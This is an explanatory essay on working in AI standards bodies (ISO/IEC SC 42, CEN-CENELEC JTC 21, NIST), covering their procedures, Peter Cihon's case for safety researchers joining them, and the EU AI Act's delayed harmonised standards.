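# Working in AI standards bodies as a career in AI governance

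## How AI standards are written and how a person joins the work

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, test or manage a product or process. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract relies on it. Committees write most standards, and their members are experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society groups.

Standards committees for artificial intelligence have existed since 2017. Some people who want to reduce the risks of AI work in them, full-time or alongside another job, hoping to influence what developers test, record and disclose. Three organisations matter most for this work. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) writes international AI standards. JTC 21 writes European ones, including those that support the EU AI Act. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes voluntary guidance.

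### Kinds of standard

A product standard covers the product itself. ISO/IEC 24970, for example, is about the logs that an AI system keeps. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it as still in development in July 2026. A process standard covers an activity, such as the steps in developing and retiring an AI system, which ISO/IEC 5338 covers. A management-system standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibilities, identifies risks, and checks and corrects its own work.

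ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the management-system standard for AI. Ashley Casovan of IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, calls it the most recognisable AI standard. Auditors certify a company against it by examining the company's procedures, and the certificate doesn't include test results for any particular model. So someone mainly concerned with how models behave would probably do better to work on testing standards, such as the ISO/IEC 42119 series that SC 42 is developing.

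Many documents fit none of these types. Some define terms, and one European standard from 2026 covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. White and Larsson (2025) write in *Who decides what's trustworthy?* that voluntary standards traditionally dealt with physical properties but have moved towards organisational and business practice since the 1990s. Casovan cites a Canadian database of 420 relevant standards and a British one of more than 500, though many of these are older data, privacy and security standards that also apply to AI.

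A newcomer should check what type of document a project will produce. International standards and technical specifications can contain requirements, but technical reports only provide information. Committees use technical specifications when a subject is still developing.

### SC 42, JTC 21 and NIST

SC 42 belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, and each country has one vote. Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings, while observing members may attend and comment. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the secretariat and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

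The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted six published SC 42 standards, 22 in development and 31 participating members. By July 2026 Portail Qualité counted 44 published and 48 in development. Smaller groups of experts, called working groups, draft the standards. In November 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed five working groups, with convenors (leaders) from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. It also listed five joint groups that SC 42 shares with other committees.

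JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their members are also national standards bodies, and CEN-CENELEC lists the Danish body as the committee's secretariat. The committee adopts international standards, many of them from SC 42, and writes its own where European law or policy needs something different. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents and 35 in development. Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee structure the largest that anyone in the standards community has seen.

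European standards place more obligations on national bodies than international ones do. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), members must normally adopt an approved European Standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO and IEC members may adopt an international standard but have no such duties. Some of JTC 21's standards can also give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

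NIST is an agency within the US Department of Commerce. It has staff rather than national members, and outsiders don't vote on what it publishes. Its best-known AI document is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. NIST staff also take part in standards committees as experts. Under the Trump administration, the agency's AI safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (IAPP).

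Outsiders contribute to NIST's work mostly in writing, by answering its requests for information and commenting on its drafts. In 2025 NIST also began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it collects outside input, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. Contributing in these ways is much less demanding than committee work because it requires no nomination or membership, but contributors take no part in NIST staff's decisions about what to keep.

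### From proposal to publication

SC 42 follows the ISO/IEC (2026) Directives, the rulebook shared by its two parent organisations. Rossi (2026) told committees in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that the new edition would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace several separate sets of rules. The usual sequence is now as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | What the draft needs to move on |
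|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and at least five of the supporters naming experts |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No fixed length | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
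| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final vote | All national bodies vote on the finished text | 6 weeks | The same two tests as at enquiry |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks | Nothing further |

Abstentions do not count in any of these votes. A "no" vote counts only if it comes with a justification at the proposal stage, or with technical comments at later stages. If a draft passes enquiry and needs no technical changes, the committee skips the final vote.

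A project has 36 months from acceptance to reach the final vote, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and the central office automatically cancels it if it misses the limit. The comment and voting periods for a draft that goes through every stage can total as little as 34 weeks, so most of the time goes on drafting and resolving comments. After the comment period on a committee draft closes, the secretariat has four weeks to compile the comments. The working group usually then goes through them, and the committee must respond to every one.

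In ISO and IEC committees, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition on an important point, and whether it comes from "an important part of the concerned interest". If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto and can only appeal. These rules give the chair a good deal of discretion and make it risky for an expert to rely on blocking a text instead of proposing a better one.

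JTC 21 follows a similar path. Its public enquiry lasts 12 weeks, though a member can ask for four more, and the final vote, called the formal vote, lasts eight weeks. The European bodies have adopted a faster procedure for some AI Act standards.

The European voting thresholds reflect the size of countries. Under CEN's rules, a project needs 55 per cent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. Under CENELEC's rules, it needs a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. An expert from Germany or France therefore has a heavier national vote behind them in JTC 21 than one from Malta, whereas the three countries' votes count equally in SC 42. According to the guidance in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, the text undergoes no technical changes between the formal vote and publication.

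### The way in

Individuals can join SC 42 or JTC 21 only through their national standards body's mirror committee, which follows the international or European committee, sends experts to it and decides the country's vote. Luxembourg has one mirror committee for both SC 42 and JTC 21, with 28 delegates. According to BIS, India's standards body, registered experts develop the working draft, and from the committee draft onwards each country gives its opinion through its mirror committee.

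A person first applies to their national body, often on behalf of an employer. Fees vary by country because the ISO/IEC rules set none for experts. INCITS, which runs the US mirror committee for SC 42, charges its members annually, while BSI in Britain does not charge committee members. Time, and sometimes travel, is usually a larger burden than fees, though committees should offer remote participation where they can.

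Some institutions help with the cost of joining. At Lund University in Sweden, the AI Lund network has supported membership in SIS/TK 421, the Swedish AI committee. White and Larsson say any employee of the university can get involved, and they think academics should take part much more than they do now.

Once on the mirror committee, a member can ask to be nominated to a working group. The national body appoints experts and enters their names in an official register. Only registered experts can take part, though a convenor may invite a guest to at most two meetings. Experts speak in a personal capacity, but CEN-CENELEC advise them to know their country's position, because a draft that ignores it may fail at the vote. An expert who stays inactive can lose their place, and the same country cannot then reappoint them to that group for a year.

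A person can also join through an organisation in liaison with the committee. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI among those with category A status, SC 42's fullest form of liaison. They cannot vote, but they can propose new standards and appoint experts, who may lead projects. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has the narrower category C status, which admits it to a single working group and does not allow its representatives to lead projects. Liaison may suit a safety organisation that works across borders better than joining country by country, though the organisation must be a non-profit with relevant expertise and win two-thirds of the participating members' votes.

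Three roles matter inside a working group:

- An expert drafts text, comments on it and argues for changes.
- A project editor keeps the document up to date and in the required form, following the group's instructions. The role is optional under the 2026 rules; without an editor, the project leader, who manages the project's progress, does the editing too.
- A convenor runs the group and reports to the parent committee, which appoints convenors for terms of up to three years with no limit on renewal.

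Editors and convenors have extra influence, but they are less free to campaign because they have to set aside their national position. Some people move between the roles. ISO/IEC JTC 1 records list Adam Leon Smith as project editor of two SC 42 documents in 2020 and as a convenor of one of its joint working groups by 2024.

Anyone who wants to see what the work is like before joining can subscribe to the newsletter of JTC 21's inclusiveness group or comment on a European draft through a national body during public enquiry.

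### An invented example: from "should" to "shall"

This example follows SC 42's procedure, but the people, text, votes and hours are invented. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still claim to follow the standard.

A committee draft on testing contains this clause: "The organization should test the AI system against adversarial inputs before release and after each significant change." Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has designed to make a system fail. Mara, a security engineer who sits on her country's mirror committee and in the working group, thinks the clause is too weak. She spends eight hours reading the draft, checking which other clauses depend on this one, and writing a comment:

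| Clause | Type | Comment | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | Technical | An organization could claim conformity without doing any adversarial testing, and its customers could not tell. | Replace "should test" with "shall test". |

This step takes technical knowledge and exact drafting. A complaint without replacement text would leave the group with little to adopt.

Comments at this stage come from national bodies, so Mara has to persuade her own mirror committee before anyone abroad sees the proposal. That takes four hours, including a meeting, and she mostly needs to be able to explain the problem to people who do not work in security. The committee agrees and submits the comment within the eight-week window.

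In the working group, Jonas, an expert from another country, objects. Many companies build on a model they have bought and cannot test it thoroughly themselves, he argues, and a company that updates its system weekly would never stop testing. Both points are fair. The convenor asks the two of them to return with a joint text, and after two calls they propose:

"The organization shall test the AI system against adversarial inputs before release, or obtain documented results of such tests from its supplier. It shall record the methods used. It should repeat the tests after each significant change."

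Mara has secured her requirement for the first test, given up the one for retesting, and gained a record that an auditor can inspect. The calls and the group's meetings take her 12 hours. The most important skill is negotiation, which here meant working out which half of the sentence Jonas could accept.

The draft goes to enquiry. Mara spends six hours checking the new version and helping her mirror committee settle its vote. Among participating members, 24 vote yes, seven vote no and three abstain, so 24 of 31 counted votes are in favour, or 77 per cent, which is above the required two-thirds. Five other national bodies vote, four for and one against. That makes eight negative votes out of 36, or 22 per cent, which is below the limit of a quarter, so the draft passes both tests. If two of the participating members in favour had voted no, the draft would still have had a two-thirds majority,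 with 22 of 31, but it would have failed because ten of 36 votes is more than a quarter.

Other comments from the enquiry lead to technical changes elsewhere in the document, so the document goes to a final vote, which takes Mara one more hour. She has spent 31 hours on one clause over roughly a year. If she had first raised the point at the final vote, the secretariat would have recorded it as "noted for future consideration" and kept it for the next review of the standard.

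## Peter Cihon's 2019 case for taking part, and the first replies

Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) argued that people worried about the long-term risks of AI should take part in standards work. He was then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. SC 42 was new, and few AI researchers had experience of standards committees. Cihon thought standards bodies could already do some of what people wanted from global AI rules, if people who cared about long-term risks joined them.

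### The argument

Cihon starts with competition between countries for AI companies. Governments offer incentives that speed up development, and they may hold back on safety rules that could drive the companies elsewhere. If every country does this, oversight weakens everywhere, so national rules may fall short.

The evidence for such a race is thin. Cihon concedes in a footnote that researchers don't often observe races to the bottom, because laws and corporate investments are slow to move. He expects less of this inertia in AI because the stakes are higher, but he offers no evidence for that. His case doesn't depend entirely on a race, since shared safety practices could be useful even if countries were not undercutting each other.

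Cihon then argues for using institutions that already exist. A new treaty organisation might suit AI well, but someone would have to create it. ISO and IEC already have procedures for getting experts from many countries to agree. Experts also have more influence there than in a legislature, where they may testify but politicians write the law. Cihon still considers standards political, because several versions of a standard can be technically sound and each will favour different companies.

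Because standards are voluntary, the argument also needs some way of getting companies to comply. Cihon describes four:

- Trade treaties can push countries towards the same standard. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, a member that regulates a product must use the international standard if an effective and appropriate one exists. Other members can challenge a law that departs from it.
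- Governments can write a standard into national law, which makes it compulsory.
- Governments can also require it of their suppliers. Managers at the US Department of Defense cite standards in requests for proposals, include them in contracts and use them to check the work.
- Market pressure does some of the rest. Large companies demand standards of their contractors, and compliance can lower insurance premiums or help in a lawsuit. A company that must comply in one big market may lobby for the same rule elsewhere, as DuPont did over ozone-depleting chemicals, so that its competitors bear the cost too.

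The trade route looks weakest. Cihon notes that countries have resolved few disputes under the agreement, that it allows exceptions for urgent safety and security problems, and that scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital goods. Law and procurement are probably stronger, because a government can use them without winning a trade dispute.

If companies do comply, Cihon expects safer practices to spread, such as designing systems to fail safely. He also expects standards to build trust between labs and between states. A lab that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about how it works without publishing its models. An early agreement on definitions or measurements can also lead to a stronger one, as when the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided the framework for the later Montreal Protocol. Finally, standards can make companies more efficient by letting them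 sell the same system in many countries and avoid duplicating each other's work.

Cihon draws his precedents from other industries. In 2017 there were nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, across 159 countries. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Nuclear regulators refer to an international standard on the safety of reactor control systems, and carmakers use a related one.

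These figures are good evidence that standards can spread and that companies will pay to comply. They are much weaker evidence that standards prevent harm, because they count certificates rather than accidents or emissions. Cihon acknowledges that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and says people should expect similarly partial success from AI standards.

### What Cihon found and recommended

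In early 2019 SC 42 had only a few projects, and Cihon judged that they mainly served market efficiency. SC 42's working group on trustworthiness was drafting three technical reports, covering the robustness of neural networks, bias, and trustworthiness in general. Technical reports cannot impose requirements on developers.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional association behind the Wi-Fi standard, was further ahead and concentrated on ethics. Anyone could join most of its AI working groups by asking. Cihon thought two of its projects were relevant to long-term risk, one on measuring transparency and one on fail-safe design. He still considered SC 42 the better long-term choice, because governments had written ISO standards into law and he could find no case of their doing the same with IEEE standards.

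Cihon calls the leading AI labs that shared his concerns "conspicuously absent" from standards work. Google and Microsoft did sit on the US mirror committee for SC 42, but no leading AI organisation sat on the British one. He also reports that IEEE's groups had very few volunteers from leading organisations, though he bases this on observation of one group and an interview with the chair of another.

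He makes four recommendations:

1. Leading labs should learn how standards work and build the capacity to take part, in-house or through partners.
2. AI researchers should join the committees, and international organisations such as the Partnership on AI should become liaisons. They can also develop a standard independently and transfer it later, as Adobe did with the PDF format.
3. Researchers should study what AI safety standards ought to contain and how to get companies and governments to adopt them.
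4. Developers should use standards to spread a culture of safety. For example, a software package could take researchers through a safety checklist before they train a model.

Only the second is clearly career advice. Cihon advises researchers to join through their national mirror committee and says the report on neural network robustness is probably the best place to start. He acknowledges that the work was preliminary. One benefit would be "career capital", the experience and standing to later help set up more useful working groups.

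Cihon does not suggest that researchers give up research for standards work. He sees it as an advantage that experts can join standards bodies while continuing their own work, which they might have to give up if they joined a regulator. His advice to labs implies jobs for standards specialists, and his third recommendation could provide enough work for a policy researcher, but he doesn't develop either into a career path.

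He offers a useful test for choosing a project, which is whether the subject matters for advanced AI and the companies involved are likely to neglect it. He thinks self-driving cars fail this test because no company or government wants a standard that endangers its own customers or citizens.

### Research that nobody is buying

Cihon's most important concession is that market forces will not get labs to adopt standards for fundamental research. His reasoning starts from the difference between standards that companies gain by following and standards that somebody has to enforce. A Wi-Fi device that can't connect to other devices is nearly worthless, so its maker follows the standard without supervision. Pollution is different, because each factory saves money by ignoring the limit while others respect it. Cihon combines this distinction with the one between products and processes:

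| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Companies gain by following it | Wi-Fi connections, shipping container sizes | Quality management, information security |
| Somebody has to enforce it | Sustainably sourced paper, EU product safety marking | Environmental management, safety of road vehicles |

A standard for conducting AI research safely would be an enforced process standard, and a particularly difficult one. A carmaker follows the road vehicle standard because regulators and import rules require it. A lab training an experimental model has no customers, import checks or procurement contracts for that model that could make it comply. The WTO agreement wouldn't help either, since it covers only products and the processes related to them. Cihon says standards for fundamental research have no precedent and are unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers and outside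 groups.

This is a serious gap for advanced AI, because a dangerous system could do harm while its developers are still training it, testing it or using it internally. A standard that customers demand at the point of sale would come too late. Information security is also a less helpful precedent than it seems from its certificate count, because Cihon himself classes it among the standards that companies gain by following.

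Cihon sketches what a research standard could look like. Before each project, researchers would complete a checklist recording exactly what the system should do, how they have made it robust and how they will check its behaviour. Further standards could define high-risk projects and set precautions for each level of risk. Eventually, outside certifiers might monitor labs' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. A committee could write the checklist fairly easily, but the monitoring would require labs to open their data centres to outsiders, and a standards body has no power to make them do so.

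If the efficiency gains from standards make AI cheaper to deploy, more money will flow into research, and labs may race harder and take fewer precautions. Cihon replies that enforced safety standards and greater trust between developers can counteract this. His reply is weak because it relies on the kind of standard he expects the market not to produce.

Cihon gives a better answer elsewhere in the report: standards work will make the industry more efficient whether or not safety researchers take part, so staying away does not slow the race. That doesn't mean a researcher who joins will achieve much, and without a deliberate effort, efficiency standards will probably come before safety standards.

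### The first replies

Cihon also announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users often choose careers by how much good they expect to do. One reader asked whether international technical standards had ever prevented a lot of harm relative to what they cost companies. The reader knew of weapons bans that seemed fairly effective, but could not think of an example from consumer products.

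Someone who had worked on energy-efficiency standards replied that countries sometimes adopt them from international organisations, and that national standards sometimes become international, as had happened quite often with the US Energy Star programme. The reply supports Cihon's account of how standards spread, but it doesn't really answer the question because it includes no estimate of costs or benefits.

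A later forum post, *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, offered payment for research into how standards had worked in the past. One commenter most wanted cases from fields where people had not yet known how to verify safety, because AI researchers would learn more from these than from the nuclear or car industries, where engineers have a much clearer idea of what to test.

The argument reached the US government quickly. In February 2019 a presidential order told NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in AI standards, and NIST asked the public for comments. In June the Center for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), together with two researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, responded with *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*. They cited Cihon and repeated his point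 that market demand understates the need for safety standards in research.

They put more weight on government as the remedy, writing that the need would go unmet without its greater involvement. They wanted it to pay for academics and start-ups to attend international meetings, fund the research that standards depend on, and signal that future standards might become procurement requirements. They also proposed five standards for NIST to consider:

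- certificates for training methods that make a system robust to unusual or adversarial inputs
- a common scale for how explainable a system is
- a way of expressing explanations in the vocabulary of a field such as medicine or finance
- a process standard for safe research and development, much like Cihon's checklist
- machine-readable declarations, in which a developer could state, for example, which side effects it had considered.

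Cihon's own research centre co-wrote the submission, so it is not independent support for his case. It mainly added proposals specific enough for an agency to act on.

In August 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, posted *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* on the same forum. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy, welcomed the post in a comment and said that little had appeared on the subject in effective altruism circles since Cihon's paper.

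Krier also cautioned that companies might not follow standards, and suggested asking what an AI equivalent of the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like. He thought consensus could be hard to reach among people with different views and incentives, and proposed imagining a negotiation with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival. He added that a good standard would need a lot of prior work on measurement.

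Another commenter argued that making transformative AI safe would take measures beyond any standard, so standards might distract careful labs, slow them down and let a careless one build it first. Someone working in the area replied that leading labs would face public scrutiny and want to be seen taking part. The objection is strongest against voluntary standards that only careful labs follow, and weaker if a law holds every lab to the same requirements.

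Cihon also commented, and was more direct about the limits of standards than he had been in 2019. He wrote that standards have trouble influencing the most advanced developers because they usually spread to everyone else the practices those developers already follow. This is a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because the most advanced labs are likely to meet new alignment problems first. He thought a separate standards organisation for AI safety could make sense, and suggested regularly surveying experts on which safety practices were ready to standardise.

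Cihon's practical advice had changed too. Because researchers' time is valuable, he wanted labs to have dedicated staff who follow the committees and call on a researcher only when needed, perhaps for one meeting or for comments on a draft. Individuals could do the same for the wider safety community, as he said Tony Barrett had done with NIST. He had favoured SC 42 in 2019 but now advised giving priority to CEN-CENELEC. The EU AI Act, still a proposal at the time, would depend on European standards, and he expected companies to use them outside Europe even if other countries did not copy the law.

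## The EU AI Act: the legal weight standards gained and why they came late

Cihon's later advice to favour CEN-CENELEC depended on the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act sets general requirements for AI systems in uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring or education. These requirements cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and European standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for those standards in May 2023. The first gained legal effect in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

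### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985 EU legislators have often written only "essential requirements" into product laws and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the subjects and sets a deadline.
2. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
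3. The Commission compares each finished standard with the Act and with its request.
4. If it approves, it cites the standard, which means publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard written in answer to such a request is a harmonised standard. Once it is cited, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption to those requirements, so an annex to each cited standard shows which clause corresponds to which part of the law.

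Companies may comply without following a cited standard, but most will probably follow it because the presumption shifts the burden of proof, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. A regulator who doubts a company that followed the standard has to show that the company broke the law, whereas a company that took its own route would have to persuade the regulator that, for example, its human oversight was good enough, without an agreed measure to judge it by. Under some product laws, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards can also avoid assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI.

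The Commission decides whether to cite a standard but doesn't write it. It told the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into AI standards in September 2025, that seven of its officials were registered observers in JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't draft or vote. For the final review, officials use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. An expert may therefore persuade the working group to adopt a text that the Commission then declines to cite.

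Citation also makes a harmonised standard part of EU law, according to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2024 the court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing several such standards. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after citation, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can issue guidance, which helps companies but gives them no presumption of conformity. It can also write "common specifications", its own technical rules, which do give that presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards failed to satisfy the Act. In the meantime, it was willing to fill gaps with guidance. This left JTC 21 in a strong position, because the Commission was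 not preparing a rival text with the same legal effect.

The procedure may change, as the Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 law that governs European standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

### EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal effect

EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Its quality management system must include written procedures for work such as testing, data management, monitoring the AI system after sale and reporting serious incidents.

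ISO/IEC 42001 already covered similar topics, but the Commission assessed it and found it insufficient for Article 17. It cited "foundational differences" between the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

ISO management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm and is mainly concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment program wrongly rejects a few disabled applicants, its maker might consider this a minor business risk, but the applicants have lost a fair chance at a job. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess effects on people, but each organisation sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept.

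The decision matters to anyone choosing between committees, because a certificate for SC 42's best-known standard gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act. Cihon's 2022 advice looks right on this point. Work in SC 42 can still reach European law through JTC 21, but only where the text fits the Act.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard. The public enquiry began on 30 October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2026). Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment, as well as national bodies. One was the consumer organisation ANEC. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that protect consumers.

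The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and publication followed in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026, when Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

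The standard took 50 weeks to go from the opening of the enquiry to citation. About three months of that passed between CEN-CENELEC adopting it and its citation.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard with requirements and guidance for providers in any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers a company's procedures, not its systems' performance, so the Commission also asked for standards on subjects such as accuracy and robustness.

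### Why the standards came late

CEN and CENELEC missed the European Commission's first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its original request, which was based on the proposal for the Act, with one based on the final law, and set a new deadline of August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that too, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

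The first deadline was probably unrealistic. It allowed 23 months, whereas ISO and IEC give a project 36 months to reach its final vote. For more than half of those 23 months, JTC 21 was working from an unfinished law. EN 18286 completed its formal vote 37 months after the first request, which is close to the normal pace for an international standard.

That defence is weaker for the other drafts. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and the structure and scope of the documents. A committee can't fix problems like these by changing a few words, because moving a requirement from one standard to another can affect both.

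JTC 21's size may also have made agreement harder. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that more than 160 people attended the committee's May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, Norway, where Commission officials stressed the urgency of delivering the standards. A large committee brings in more points of view, but under consensus rules it also has more objections to resolve.

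In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, with the aim of having the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes:

- A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry.
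- If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish it. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

Experts outside the small group have good reason to object. They joined to write the standards, but they can only comment on these six drafts after others have finished them. Anyone who joins now can't enter the group, because it is limited to people who were already active. The second change could matter even more. A national body might point out a serious weakness during the enquiry and still see the draft published without a fix. Companies can rely on that version once the Commission cites it.

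CEN-CENELEC answers that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication. National bodies can still vote against a draft, but a vote applies to the whole text, so it is of little use to an expert who supports most of it and wants to change one clause. The measures therefore make it more important to work early and to persuade a member of the small group before the enquiry starts.

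EN 18286 went through a formal vote despite the new option to skip it, so it is not an example of the fastest route.

### The new deadlines and the unfinished standards

Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026. For uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the rules were due to apply six days later, on 2 August, and the new date is 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

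In the recitals, where legislators give their reasons, the European Union lists the late standards as one cause of the delay. The others it lists are the lack of common specifications and guidance, and national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. So the standards bodies were not solely responsible, and finishing the standards on time might not have been enough to keep the original date.

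The postponement also has a lasting effect. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Each month that slow standards delay the rules therefore lets more systems onto the market under this exemption.

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. The table shows the status of each on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its briefing.

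| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 published and cited |
| Risk management | In development |
| Data quality and governance | In development |
| Record keeping (logs) | In development |
| Transparency and information for users | In development |
| Human oversight | In development |
| Accuracy | In development |
| Robustness | In development |
| Cybersecurity | In development |
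| Conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules) | In development |

JTC 21's count of 18 published documents in July 2026 can therefore mislead, because almost none of them had legal effect under the Act.

CEN-CENELEC will probably miss its latest target for at least some of these subjects. A public enquiry takes 12 weeks, so any draft that had not entered one by early October can't be ready by the end of 2026. If a draft entered its enquiry in early December 2026 and took as long as EN 18286, the Commission would cite it around 19 November 2027, two weeks before the first high-risk rules apply, and companies would have almost no time to adapt. Skipping the formal vote would save time, while a failed enquiry or a refusal to cite would probably delay a standard until after the rules apply.

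### Processes and technical specifications

A 2025 Oxford paper argued that standards bodies are better suited to higher-level processes than to detailed technical specifications. EN 18286 seems to support this. It was the first standard through the procedure, and it sets out how companies should organise their work, while the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are unfinished. The Commission's complaint about the level of technical detail in the drafts also fits this view.

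But risk management is also a process, and that standard is unfinished too. ISO/IEC 42001 also weakens the argument, because its committee finished a high-level process standard in 2023 and the Commission still couldn't use it. With only one success among several process standards, the evidence for the argument is modest.

How much people already know about a subject may matter more. Companies have used quality management systems for decades, so the drafters of EN 18286 had plenty of practice to draw on. Researchers have no comparably settled way to test whether an AI system is robust in every use the Act covers, the measurement problem Krier raised in 2022.

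The Commission can't avoid the difficulty by accepting only process standards. Its checklist favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources, and it calls for reproducible tests. A committee will struggle to write such requirements and tests if the underlying science is missing. A researcher who can develop a reliable test might therefore do more good by publishing it and then taking it to a working group than by spending the same months in drafting meetings.

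The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions the requirements raise. Testing can't easily settle, for example, how much risk to a person's fundamental rights is acceptable. Under the Commission's checklist, drafters must also not interpret the law, so a committee that tried to answer such questions could put the citation at risk.

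### General-purpose models

The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems, which is its most important limit for people worried about advanced AI. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for these models, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026.

Developers of these models can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission has endorsed. They may rely on the code to show that they comply, but unlike a harmonised standard, it gives them no presumption of conformity. The Commission nonetheless describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools.

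JTC 21's work can still affect a general-purpose model indirectly. If a company builds a recruitment tool on the model, the tool has to meet the high-risk requirements, and the company may ask the model's developer for test results or documentation. But this influence depends on how the model is used, and it comes too late to fill the gap in Cihon's 2019 argument, which concerned models still in the lab.

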